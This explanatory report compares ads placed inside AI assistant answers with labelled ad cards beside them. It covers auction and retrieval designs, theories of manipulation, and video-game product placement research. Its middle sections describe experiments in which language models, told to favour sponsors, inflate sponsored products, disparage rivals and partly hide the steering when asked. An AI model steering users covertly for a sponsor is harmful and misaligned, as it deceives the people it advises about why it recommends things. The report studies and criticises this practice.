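# Advertising inside an AI assistant's answers compared with ads beside them: which carries the greater risk of manipulation?

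## What embedded and adjacent ads are, and how each is produced

AI assistants such as ChatGPT write their answers using a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A company that runs an assistant can sell ads in a box next to the answer or inside the answer itself. This report asks which carries the greater risk of manipulating the reader. A version of the question is older in video games, where a racing game can show a brand on a billboard beside the track or make the player drive the brand's car to win.

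An adjacent ad is a paid unit that appears above, below or beside the answer and is visually separate from it. An embedded ad is paid promotion within the text of the answer. Marketing research makes a similar distinction between overt advertising, such as billboards and web banners, and covert advertising, such as product placement, where the advertiser hides the intent to promote. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch et al., 2026) applies both terms to embedded ads in chatbot answers, so embedded ads are not always covert. Overt ones praise the product effusively or give it a large share of the text, while covert ones mention it as one option among several.

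### One request, four replies

Suppose a beginner asks an assistant which running shoes to buy, and a shoemaker called Merrow is paying for promotion. (Merrow and its rivals are invented.) With no money involved, the assistant might write:

> For two or three runs a week, you need a cushioned everyday shoe that fits well. The Larch One ($90) is soft and cheap. The Tarn Daily ($110) is firmer and lasts longer. The Merrow Glide ($150) is light but costs more than most beginners need to spend.

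This is the baseline answer, which the assistant would have given if nobody had paid. An adjacent ad leaves that answer unchanged and adds a card below it with the word "Sponsored", a picture of the Glide and the line "Light cushioning for every run".

An embedded ad can also leave every one of those sentences standing. The assistant gives the same answer, but after the sentence about the Glide comes a new one: "Merrow gives new runners 60 days to return the Glide for free." Or the payment can reach the whole reply:

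> For a first pair, the Merrow Glide is hard to beat. Its light, springy foam takes the strain out of early runs, which matters when you are trying to build a habit. The Larch One is cheaper, though some runners find it wears out quickly. The Tarn Daily is another option.

The statements in this last version could all be true, but it omits the Glide's price, moves the warning from the Glide to the Larch, and reduces the Tarn's description to a few words. This is steering, which means wording or selecting an answer so that the user is more likely to choose the sponsor's product.

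It is tempting to treat "embedded or adjacent" as a single switch. The replies in fact differ in four ways.

| Reply | Where the ad sits | Label | Rest of the answer | Model told to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | Nowhere | None needed | Baseline | No |
| Card | Below the answer | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| Inserted sentence | Inside the answer | No, though it could have one | Unchanged | No |
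| Steered answer | Throughout the answer | No | Changed | Yes |

Other combinations are possible. A provider could label the inserted sentence, or print a labelled card under a steered answer. In the second case, the label would apply only to the card, and the steering would go undisclosed. An experimenter who compares the card with the steered answer changes all four factors at once, and so cannot tell which of them influenced the buyer.

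*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested some of these variables separately. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books in a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people pick an eBook, most of them with the help of a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first in a row of suggestions and described every book neutrally. Another kept the same screen but told the model to nudge people towards the sponsored books, so the two differed only in that instruction. A further condition kept the instruction and added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, which isolates the effect of disclosure. The study did not isolate the effect of position, because none of its five conditions put a labelled card beside an otherwise neutral answer.

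### Matching and auctioning a separate unit

The card is the simplest to produce. In ChatGPT, it sits below the response and consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a landing page, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. The advertiser sets a maximum bid per thousand views or per click (OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click) and can add "context hints" that describe conversations where the product would be relevant.

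When a user writes something, the ad system compares the conversation with those hints, the ad's wording and its landing page. If ad personalisation is on, it also uses signals from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. It then ranks the eligible ads. OpenAI described the ranking as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" in an earlier version of the guide, but the newer version doesn't include that phrase.

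In the textbook form of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. Suppose Merrow bids $2 a click and its relevance to the beginner's question is 0.9, while a watchmaker bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2. Merrow scores 1.8 and the watchmaker 1.0, so Merrow wins every time and pays 1.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.11, per click.

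An LLM takes part in this process too. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI uses a custom LLM to interpret what the user wants over several turns, run the auctions and serve the placements. An ad can be selected by a language model without being embedded, because the distinction depends on whether information flows from the ad into the answer. OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. The ad system receives the conversation, but by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad, and a user who wants to discuss it has to share it through a menu. If the system works as OpenAI describes, the wording of the baseline answer is unchanged.

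One format now in testing does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The ad itself is adjacent, but the user then talks only to the sponsored agent, so there is no unpaid answer for the ad to appear beside.

### Inserting an ad into a finished answer

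The remaining methods come from research. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented production system that disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most conservative of the research designs. The LLM first writes an ordinary answer without any information about ads. The system then divides the answer into segments and treats each gap between two segments as a possible ad slot. Advertisers submit finished ads and bid on "genres", broad categories such as hotels, airlines or food, in advance, so they never see what the user wrote. For each slot, the platform estimates how well each genre fits the surrounding text. An ad's value in a slot is the sum, over all genres,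 of the advertiser's bid on the genre multiplied by the genre's fit. The auction picks the set of placements with the highest total value, with at most one ad per slot and one slot per advertiser.

Winners pay according to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each one for the value the others lose because of its presence. Xu and colleagues give the example of an answer about travel that has room for two ads. Alpha Trip, a travel firm, splits a bid of X evenly between airlines and hotels, while Beta Buy bids 20 on electronics. Near the top of the answer, airlines and hotels both get the maximum fit of 1.0, so Alpha Trip's bid counts in full. Beta Buy's bid counts as only 5 because electronics have little to do with the passage. Alpha Trip therefore wins that slot if X is above 5, and pays 5. In either case, a third firm, Gamma Map, wins the slot next to some neighbourhood walks,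 with a combined value of 16.25 from several genres.

Much depends on the estimate of fit. Xu and colleagues had LLMs rate each pairing of genre and slot from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with those of 36 people across 310 pairings. The best models' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human average, and GPT-5's ratings tracked the average of the other raters more closely than those of 29 of the 36 people did. The people were a highly educated group in China and judged only seven answers, so this level of agreement may not hold for other users. Speed seems to be less of an obstacle, since an auction with 100,000 advertisers and 100 slots took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

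This design produces the inserted sentence in the shoe example. It keeps the baseline answer's sentences in their original order. Because the ad's wording is fixed in advance, the provider can screen it for false claims and mark exactly where it begins and ends. The ad still counts as embedded because the reader sees it in the middle of the answer. Drawing a box around it would make it more like an adjacent ad, and at some point the difference between the two kinds becomes a matter of page layout.

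The auction favours the place where an ad fits best. Xu and colleagues want this because a fitting ad disrupts the reader less, but the same fit could well make an unmarked ad harder to notice. They also warn that a provider paid per view or per click has a reason to prefer longer conversations with more room for ads, and may shape its "organic" answers accordingly. Selling ads can therefore slowly change the baseline answer even when the ads themselves leave it intact, and this concern applies equally to cards below the answer.

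### Retrieving ads as source material

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database for documents related to the user's request and gives them to the LLM before it writes. Many assistants use RAG to bring facts into their answers. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie et al., 2024) applies the same method to a database of ads.

Their system holds an auction for each segment of the answer, which may be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Unlike the auction for cards, it is a weighted lottery:

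chance of selection = (bid × relevance) ÷ (the sum of bid × relevance over all competing ads)

Merrow's bid times its relevance is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the watchmaker's is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. If only these two compete, Merrow's chance of getting into the answer is 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64%, and the watchmaker's is about 36%, even though it has little to do with running. A third competitor would lower both chances. For example, a sock brand that bid 1 at a relevance of 0.7 would reduce Merrow's to 1.8 ÷ 3.5, or about 51%.

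Hajiaghayi and colleagues' numbers are consistent with the rule. In their main test, a user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented companies compete.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Share of the total (4.83) | Published chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven (bookshop) | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 0.540 | 0.54 |
| Velora (electronics) | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.224 | 0.22 |
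| MassMart (retailer) | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.128 | 0.13 |
| EspressoEdge (coffee) | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.108 | 0.11 |

To run the lottery, the system multiplies each product by a random factor and takes the highest result. The winner pays, per click, the lowest bid that would have won with the same random factors. The lottery comes from RAG, which in its original form draws documents at random, with better odds for those that match the request more closely. Hajiaghayi and colleagues took that rule as given and worked out that it maximises a measure of advertisers' welfare that falls to zero if any ad has no chance of appearing. Under such a rule, even the coffee chain has an 11% chance of appearing in an answer about novels.

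"Relevance" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The theory assumes that it is proportional to the probability that the user clicks on the ad, and the experiments estimate it from the similarity between texts. Neither click probability nor text similarity measures whether the product would suit the person who asked.

The step that matters most for the user comes after the auction, when the winning advertiser's text goes into the LLM's prompt. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer the question while advertising the company, to join the two "very naturally" and to avoid simply adding the ad at the end. In their examples of ad-free answers, the model recommends three novels: *The Help*, *A Tree Grows in Brooklyn* and *The Secret Life of Bees*. In a published sample with one ad per sentence, only *The Help* is left. The second sentence suggests shopping at MassMart,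 and the third recommends a visit to EspressoEdge. These are only a few samples, and their three-sentence limit left very little room for both ads and books, but they show how an ad added before the model writes its answer can displace advice.

The quality score in the same experiments does not reflect this loss. Hajiaghayi and colleagues measured how similar each finished text was to an ad-free answer. Over all three sentences, the versions with woven-in ads scored about 0.70 to 0.72 out of 1, while a version that appended the ads at the end, without using the LLM to work them into the text, scored 0.67. Appending scored lowest because the score covers the whole text, including the ads, and is higher when the ads blend in smoothly.

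Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LERA*, propose a later version without the lottery. Their system shortlists ads by bid and text similarity, then has an LLM score each ad and a "no ad" option, with the scores summing to 1. Each score is multiplied by the option's bid, which is fixed at 1 for "no ad", and the highest product wins. This gives the user limited protection, because an ad can win even when the LLM scores "no ad" higher. If the ad scores 0.3 and "no ad" scores 0.7, the ad wins once its bid exceeds 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The winning ad's description is then added to the prompt, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this can alter the flow, tone, specificity and length of the entire answer.

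Researchers have also worked on making the transition from answer to ad less abrupt. To build *NaiAD*, a collection of 58,999 answers containing ads, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had a model write a "logical bridge" from the user's question to the advertiser's selling point before composing the reply. They sorted these bridges by meaning and found four groups. One links the question and the brand through shared values, and another through a shared style or way of life. A third compares the care that the user's task demands with the care that goes into the product. The last responds to the feeling behind the question by offering the product as relief. For example, a beginner who seems nervous about running in public might read that the right shoe gives confidence.

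None of these retrieval designs is guaranteed to preserve the baseline answer, the one the model would give without the ad. The model writes once, with the ad already in its input, and may never produce that baseline.

### Telling the model to favour a sponsor

A provider can steer an answer without running an auction inside it, by choosing a sponsor through a commercial deal and adding an instruction to the text the model receives before the user's request. Salvi and colleagues gave five leading models such an instruction and compared how each described sponsored and other books within the same conversation.

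Without the instruction, the descriptions used nearly indistinguishable language. When given the instruction, the models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in the sponsored descriptions. In descriptions of unsponsored books, caveats and warnings were 55 points more common, and flat, perfunctory treatment was 42 points more common. The steered shoe answer above follows this pattern, with doubts about the Larch and few words on the Tarn.

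When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide what they were doing, most of these gaps narrowed. The gap in length fell to 29 words and the gap in perfunctory treatment to 8 points, but the gap in caveats about rivals remained at 38 points. When "Sponsored" labels and a warning were added, the models used these techniques almost as much as before, and occasionally tried to present sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label beside a sponsored book therefore marks the praise for that book but not the criticism of its rivals.

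Some researchers have designed auctions for this kind of influence too. Heineking and colleagues describe a proposal in which each advertiser has its own LLM and the LLMs write the answer jointly, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each LLM assigns probabilities to the next token, and a higher bid gives its probabilities more weight. In a related proposal, the system looks for the answer that best serves all the advertisers together, but a limit on how far it may depart from what a neutral model would write gives the user some protection. The whole text may still lean slightly towards whoever paid, and there is no particular sentence that a provider could label.

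Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a way that still works when there is no such sentence. They take the probability that the assistant recommends a product, or that the user selects it, when the sponsor has intervened, and subtract the probability without the intervention, for the same user and context. An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the baseline is a spread of possible answers, and a single reply is weak evidence. If the Merrow Glide came first in 20 of 100 unsponsored answers to the beginner's question and in 65 of 100 sponsored ones, the influence on that recommendation would be 45 percentage points. This comparison requires many runs and a version of the assistant with the sponsorship switched off, which the provider has but the user does not.

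## When advertising counts as manipulation

If a sponsor's money makes an assistant recommend the Merrow Glide more often, even by 45 percentage points, that influence is not necessarily manipulation. Shop displays, friends and clearly labelled ads also change what people buy. Whether the influence is manipulation depends on what the user knows about it and on which account of manipulation one accepts.

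### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Marketing researchers usually study the user's side of this through the persuasion knowledge model. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn how marketers try to persuade them and use that knowledge to cope with each new attempt. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

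The central step in the model is a "change of meaning". For example, a customer enjoys a compliment on their taste until they notice that it came from someone who works in the shop. In the steered shoe answer, the remark that the Glide's foam "takes the strain out of early runs" reads as advice until the reader learns that Merrow paid for it, when it becomes a sales line. The reader can give the remark less weight, look elsewhere for drawbacks or think less of the assistant only after making that connection.

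People therefore need to recognise an ad to defend themselves against it, but they can notice a label and still believe the claim. They can also reasonably decide that the offer is a good one. Friestad and Wright described people using ads to refine their opinions of products and the companies behind them, with resistance as only one possible result.

According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that mentally busy people make less use of what they know about persuasion when a seller's ulterior motive is not obvious. Someone absorbed in choosing a first pair of running shoes is in much the same position when reading an answer with no visible seller. Psychologists have also documented a "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because the reason to doubt it loses its force sooner than the message does. An ad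 label that makes readers skeptical at first may therefore have less effect a week later, whether the ad appeared inside the answer or below it.

### How much to discount

In a simple case, we can calculate the right amount of discounting. Suppose half of all running shoes would suit our beginner, and an independent assistant recommends 80% of the suitable ones and 20% of the unsuitable ones. Out of 100 shoes, it recommends 40 that are suitable and 10 that aren't. A recommendation therefore raises the probability that a shoe is suitable from 50% to 80% (40 out of 50).

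If the assistant recommends a shoe because somebody paid, and would have done so whatever its quality, the recommendation is not evidence that the shoe is good, and the probability that it is good stays at 0.5. A reader who knows which recommendations are paid should use that figure for those and a separate one for unpaid recommendations.

Now remove the labels. If one recommendation in five is paid and the reader cannot tell which, the right figure for every recommendation is a weighted average:

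0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

The loss is larger if sponsors back one in five of all the shoes and the assistant recommends every sponsored one. Out of 100 shoes, it recommends all 20 sponsored ones, of which 10 suit the user, and 40 of the other 80, of which 32 suit. A third of its recommendations are paid, and the correct probability that a recommended shoe suits the user is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70.

In the milder case, a reader who calculates the odds correctly overrates the sponsor's shoe by 24 points and underrates each honestly recommended shoe by 6. The honest recommendations become less useful because they appear alongside paid ones. A buyer who wants to be 75% sure before spending money would stop acting on any of the recommendations. A reader who assumes every recommendation is independent rates the honestly recommended shoes correctly, but overrates the sponsor's shoe by 30 points.

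Accurate labels restore the figures of 0.8 and 0.5, as does a labelled card below the answer if the provider keeps its promise that ads won't influence answers. The arithmetic also depends on payment being unrelated to quality, which defenders of advertising would dispute.

### Hidden influence

Philosophers disagree about how far manipulation depends on whether the person recognizes the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that it depends on this almost entirely. They define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, which the person either is unaware of or has trouble noticing because it undermines assumptions people can usually rely on. Persuasion differs because it offers reasons or incentives openly, and coercion differs because the person understands what is happening, even though only one acceptable option is left. A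 manipulated person acts partly on somebody else's reasons while taking them for their own.

On this account, an influence can be hidden even when every word of the message is true. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can guess why the warnings are there. But if it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them in the hope that people would switch from smoking to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Someone who asks an assistant for advice similarly assumes that it mentions a shoe because the shoe is relevant to the question. An unlabelled paid sentence about Merrow's 60-day returns makes that assumption false, even if Merrow honours every return.

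Influence counts as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden and it actually affects the person's decision. Because such effects are hard to establish, Susser and colleagues also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An unlabelled ad embedded in an answer fits that description whether or not a particular reader buys the product. Exploiting a weakness or targeting an individual makes a practice worse, but neither is required for it to be manipulative.

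### Manipulation in plain sight

The obvious difficulty is that some manipulation seems entirely open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply with an example in which friends parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. If the person cannot resist, they argue, the friends have used coercion, but someone who could resist and drinks anyway has still made their own choice, though for a bad reason.

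Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how targeting works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She tries to ignore them but still begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children. Klenk holds that the marketers manipulate her even though they hide nothing from her.

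He also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a pushy car salesman stops being a manipulator whenever a customer sees through him. This shifts responsibility towards the customer, and governments may prefer teaching the public to be alert over restraining the people doing the influencing. The idea of a manipulative practice answers part of this objection, because it depends on the strategy, not on whether a particular customer notices it, but it does not help with Zaire.

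Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. Whether the influence is manipulative depends on how the manipulator chose the method, not on whether good reasons exist. A sponsor may sincerely believe that the Glide is an excellent shoe and still manipulate if it chooses its wording purely because that wording sells.

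In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks instead at the state of mind the influence is meant to produce. On this view, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals. Noggle's later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "Mistake Account", also counts pressure that gets people to act against their better judgement as manipulation. An assistant that kept bringing up the Glide until a tired user gave in could therefore be manipulating the user openly.

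The accounts give different verdicts on the three kinds of ad.

| Manipulation as | Unlabelled embedded ad | Labelled embedded ad | Labelled adjacent ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if someone intends the concealment and it affects the choice | Only where the influence reaches beyond the label | Usually not, unless the targeting is hidden |
| Inducing faulty beliefs, attention or emotions | Yes, if it is meant to pass as independent advice or to inflate the product | Depends on the content | Depends on the content |
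| Careless influence | Yes, if the wording is chosen for sales alone | Same test | Same test |

A labelled embedded ad is hard to classify under the hidden-influence account, because a label on the praise for the Glide discloses that influence but leaves any sponsored criticism of the Larch One hidden.

An ad beside an answer can still be manipulative even if it is labeled. Susser and colleagues consider their clearest example to be a leaked Facebook document that reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. Facebook denied offering such targeting. If it did, few of those teenagers would have known why they were seeing that ad at that moment, and a "Sponsored" label would not have explained it. An ad for running shoes under a question about running shoes doesn't raise this concern, but an ad chosen because of something the user confided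 weeks earlier might.

The hidden-influence account is the most useful for comparing the two formats because it is the only one on which visibility itself matters. Klenk's test applies regardless of where the ad appears and would count much ordinary advertising as manipulation, including many ad cards. He accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. Still, Zaire's case suggests that labelling an ad does not rule out manipulation.

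### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei set the word "manipulation" aside and measure only the change in the outcome. In symbols, the comparison behind the 45-point example is:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here *x* is the product recommended or chosen, *u* is the user's preferences, *c* is the context, π is the intervention, and ∅ means no intervention. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and marks a change that somebody makes deliberately while leaving everything else alone. It matters because people who saw a Merrow ad were probably already shopping for shoes, so comparing them with people who didn't see one would be misleading.

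The formula covers more than advertising. A provider may favour its own products, and outsiders may plant text on web pages in the hope that an assistant will repeat it. Planted text can affect even an assistant that carries no ads.

Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers, according to what they change.

1. *Product mentions.* The assistant names a specific product. A labelled card and a recommendation woven into the text both belong here.
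2. *Framing.* The answer favours a category or a way of looking at the problem. Someone who asks why they are always tired might hear about vitamin deficiencies and little about sleep, because supplement makers paid.
3. *Redirection of actions.* The assistant steers what happens next, through a link, a suggested question or its choice of tool. If an assistant booking a trip searches only Expedia, anything available only through Booking.com never comes up.
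4. *Shaping of preferences.* Over many conversations, the user comes to want different things. A runner might gradually learn to judge every shoe by its weight.

Framing can promote a product even when no one changes the recommendation itself. Suppose the assistant recommends the Glide in 60% of answers that are mainly about light shoes and in 10% of all others. Without sponsorship, it writes mainly about light shoes 20% of the time, so the Glide's overall chance of being recommended is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If a sponsor pays to raise the share of answers about light shoes to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The sponsor's influence is 25 percentage points, although it did not pay for any sentence about Merrow.

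There is some evidence that emphasis can influence people in this way. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Tohidi, Haider and Watts in which LLM-written articles shifted readers' views on policy through selective emphasis, with no loss of factual accuracy. Qiu and Mei concede that much of the evidence on the upper three tiers shows only that such influence is feasible, and that there is limited direct evidence of deployed systems shaping people's preferences for commercial purposes.

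The tiers do not correspond exactly to the two formats. A card normally stays in the first tier, while a steered answer can mention a product, frame the problem and suggest a next step at once. But a sponsored follow-up question below an answer is visually separate and still redirects what the user does. Perplexity tried this format and has reportedly phased it out.

### The answer the user never sees

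Qiu and Mei argue that even a reader who spots an embedded ad cannot easily discount it, because the reader does not know which product, comparison or evidence the answer would otherwise have included.

When an independent assistant leaves out a shoe, that is also evidence about whether the shoe suits the user. Of 100 shoes, it leaves out 10 that suit and 40 that don't, so a shoe it leaves out has only a 0.2 chance of suiting. Suppose the baseline answer would have recommended the Larch One and left out the Glide, but Merrow's payment makes the assistant recommend the Glide and leave out the Larch One.

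| What the reader sees and does | Chance the Glide suits | Chance the Larch suits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline answer with a labelled card below | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Steered answer, ad unnoticed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Steered answer, praise for the Glide discounted | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Steered answer, everything discounted | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reader in the third row recognises the ad and discounts the praise by the right amount, but still prefers the wrong shoe because the answer also made the Larch look worse, with no sign that Merrow was involved. The reader in the last row distrusts the whole answer, which protects them from Merrow's influence, but they learn nothing from it.

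An ad inserted into a finished answer avoids this problem, since a reader who recognises the sentence can skip it, which is the case in the first row. But users can't reliably tell which kind of system wrote the reply. Asking again in a new conversation probably won't help, since the same sponsor may be paying for that answer too.

### When a paid suggestion helps

Defenders of advertising argue that it tells people what is for sale, which helps them choose. Qiu and Mei accept a version of this. People have limited attention and too much to read, and a system that brings up a relevant product may save them effort. A beginner worried about wasting money could be glad to learn about the 60-day returns, which the baseline answer left out. The baseline answer may itself be poor.

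Payment could signal quality. If makers of suitable shoes were twice as likely to sponsor them, a paid recommendation would raise the probability that a shoe suits the buyer from 0.5 to about 0.67. If one in five unmarked recommendations were paid for, the probability across all of them would be about 0.77 instead of 0.74, high enough for the cautious buyer to keep listening. But this pattern isn't guaranteed, because an auction that ranks ads by bid and likely clicks favors whoever earns most from each click, and that may be the maker of an overpriced shoe.

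The argument is a good reason to show people relevant offers but a much weaker reason to hide who paid for them, because a labelled sentence or card could have included the same information about returns. The strongest case for concealment would be that labels make people dismiss offers they would have liked, and experiments would have to test whether they do.

A benefit to the user would not settle the moral question either. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) discusses two objections to manipulation. The first is that it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, even when things turn out well. The second concerns welfare. Manipulation replaces the choices of people who must live with the results, and who tend to know their own circumstances, with the choices of outsiders who lack that knowledge. Merrow, for example, does not know what the beginner can afford.

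### What researchers can measure

No experiment can show which account of manipulation is correct. Klenk's test concerns the aims of whoever chose the wording, so applying it requires evidence from prompts, auction rules and company documents. Users' behaviour can provide evidence on four other points.

The first is recognition, the share of users who realise that a piece of content is advertising. A good study also counts how often users mistake ordinary advice for advertising, because someone who suspects every brand name will catch every ad without being able to tell ads from advice.

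Discounting is how far a user's confidence falls once they know about the payment. In the shoe example, confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A fall to 0.7 would be too small, and a fall to 0.2 would be too large because taking money to recommend a shoe is not evidence that the shoe is bad. It also matters whether the doubt spreads to unpaid recommendations.

Researchers can measure how much sponsorship changes people's choices by randomly assigning them to sponsored and unsponsored versions of an assistant and comparing how often they pick the sponsor's product. People may not pick what the assistant recommends, so a large change in its answers may produce a small change in purchases.

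Establishing harm also requires comparing what users ended up with to what they would have chosen after seeing the baseline answer. A beginner who buys the $150 Glide when the $90 Larch would have served just as well is $60 worse off. Another beginner, who would otherwise have bought a shoe that hurt, may be better off for having seen the ad, but a count of sponsored purchases would include both without distinguishing them.

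## Experiments with products built into video games

According to *The Sponsored Avatar* (Chambers, 2005), brands have appeared in video games since at least the early 1980s, when Sega's racing games showed Marlboro billboards. Researchers have since tested the effect of making a brand part of the gameplay instead of the background. Their results are relevant to ads inside an assistant's answers, although the comparison is limited because playing a game differs from asking for advice.

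### From the roadside to the plot

The kind of placement least integrated into a game is a billboard in the background. Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign bought billboards in the racing game *Burnout Paradise*, and players drove past without having to interact with them (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Bartholow, 2016, *Brief use of a specific gun in a violent game*).

Jeffrey Dickstein, a sales manager at the game publisher Ubisoft, described some placements more closely tied to the game to the trade magazine License Global (2018). An advertiser could have a billboard that players must pass to complete a mission, or could pay to have its product appear in the plot or be used by the hero. In *CSI: 3 Dimensions of Murder*, Visa's fraud service exposes a character who has faked her own death. In *Splinter Cell: Pandora Tomorrow*, the spy Sam Fisher talks to his superiors on one Sony Ericsson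 phone and photographs suspects with another, so the player uses the product throughout the job.

*Digital Gaming and the Advertising Landscape* (de la Hera, 2019) describes *20 Lives*, a 2005 online adventure game from Nokia that set players one challenge a day for twenty days. The challenges advertised Nokia's devices by including information about them, and players needed that information to pass a final test.

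Game companies also build in products in two ways that resemble the methods for putting ads in assistants' answers. Ubisoft marked some surfaces as ad spaces, and an outside company filled them while people played, so the same billboard could show Coke on one visit and Chrysler on the next. This is close to inserting a finished ad into a finished answer. The Visa storyline had to be planned while the writers were still working on the plot, much as a retrieved ad reaches the model before it writes the answer.

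*The effect of ad integration and interactivity on young teenagers' memory* (Daems, De Pelsmacker and Moons, 2019) distinguishes between a brand's place in the content (integration) and what people do with the brand (interactivity). The Visa plot is highly integrated even if the player never touches a Visa card. An ad embedded in an assistant's answer is usually also integrated but not interactive, because the user only reads it.

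### The average effects

Much of the research concerns advergames, games built to advertise a single brand. *The Gamification of Branded Content* (van Berlo, van Reijmersdal and Eisend, 2021) combines 38 data sets from experiments that compared an advergame with another kind of ad or with no advertising. It reports each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no difference and a positive number means the advergame scored higher.

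| Outcome | Data sets | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the brand | 8 | 1,669 | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.03 | Other ads |
| Attitude to the brand, including intention to buy | 32 | 5,048 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 | Other ads or no ad |
| Recognition as advertising | 7 | 1,721 | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.07 | Other ads |
| Choice of the brand or product | 9 | 2,177 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | Other ads or no ad |

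On average, players remembered the brand less and were less likely to see the game as advertising, yet they liked the brand slightly more and chose it more often. These averages can't establish that the ad worked because people failed to notice it, since they come from overlapping but different sets of studies. Each experiment would have to show that link among its own participants.

All four effects are small. As a rough guide, if half of all the people in an experiment chose the brand, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 58% of those who played the advergame chose it, compared with 42% of those who didn't play.

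Some of the choice experiments compared an advergame with no advertising at all (last column), so the average partly shows that advergames work, not that they work better than a banner. Even a direct comparison with a television commercial changes many things at once, as van Berlo and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments that vary the placement within a single game avoid some of this problem.

### Memory of the brand

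Herrewijn and Poels (2014), in *Recall and recognition of in-game advertising*, built a kart-racing track lined with billboards for well-known brands. Some billboards hung from bridges over the road, in the centre of the screen, others stood at the roadside, and both positions had large and small ones. Thirty-one people, most of them experienced players, drove the track twice and saw four different brands each time. They then named the brands they could remember and picked names and logos from lists.

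Converted into percentages, the results were as follows.

| Billboard | Brand recalled without help | Name recognised | Logo recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, centre | 27% | 44% | 52% |
| Small, centre | 19% | 32% | 40% |
| Large, roadside | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| Small, roadside | 8% | 13% | 19% |

Position seems to matter more than size, but with so few players, only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically reliable on all three measures. Every central billboard advertised chocolate and every roadside one advertised a soft drink, so the product could explain some of the apparent effect of position.

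The players used an ordinary gamepad for one race and a motion-sensing steering wheel for the other. They found the wheel harder to control, and they recalled an average of 0.4 of the four brands with it, compared with 1.0 with the gamepad. Herrewijn and Poels explain this by arguing that attention is limited, so a player who is struggling to steer has little left for billboards.

Lee and Faber (2007) tested a similar idea by telling some players that a high score might earn a reward, as Rumpf (2015) explains in *The Role of Context Intensity and Working Memory Capacity*. Experienced players who were not offered a reward recognised brands near the centre of the action more easily than those at the edge. This difference disappeared among experienced players who were trying for the reward. *How gamers process in-game brand placements under different game-involvement conditions*, an experiment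 with 240 student gamers, also found that people recalled a prominent brand better when they were less involved in the game.

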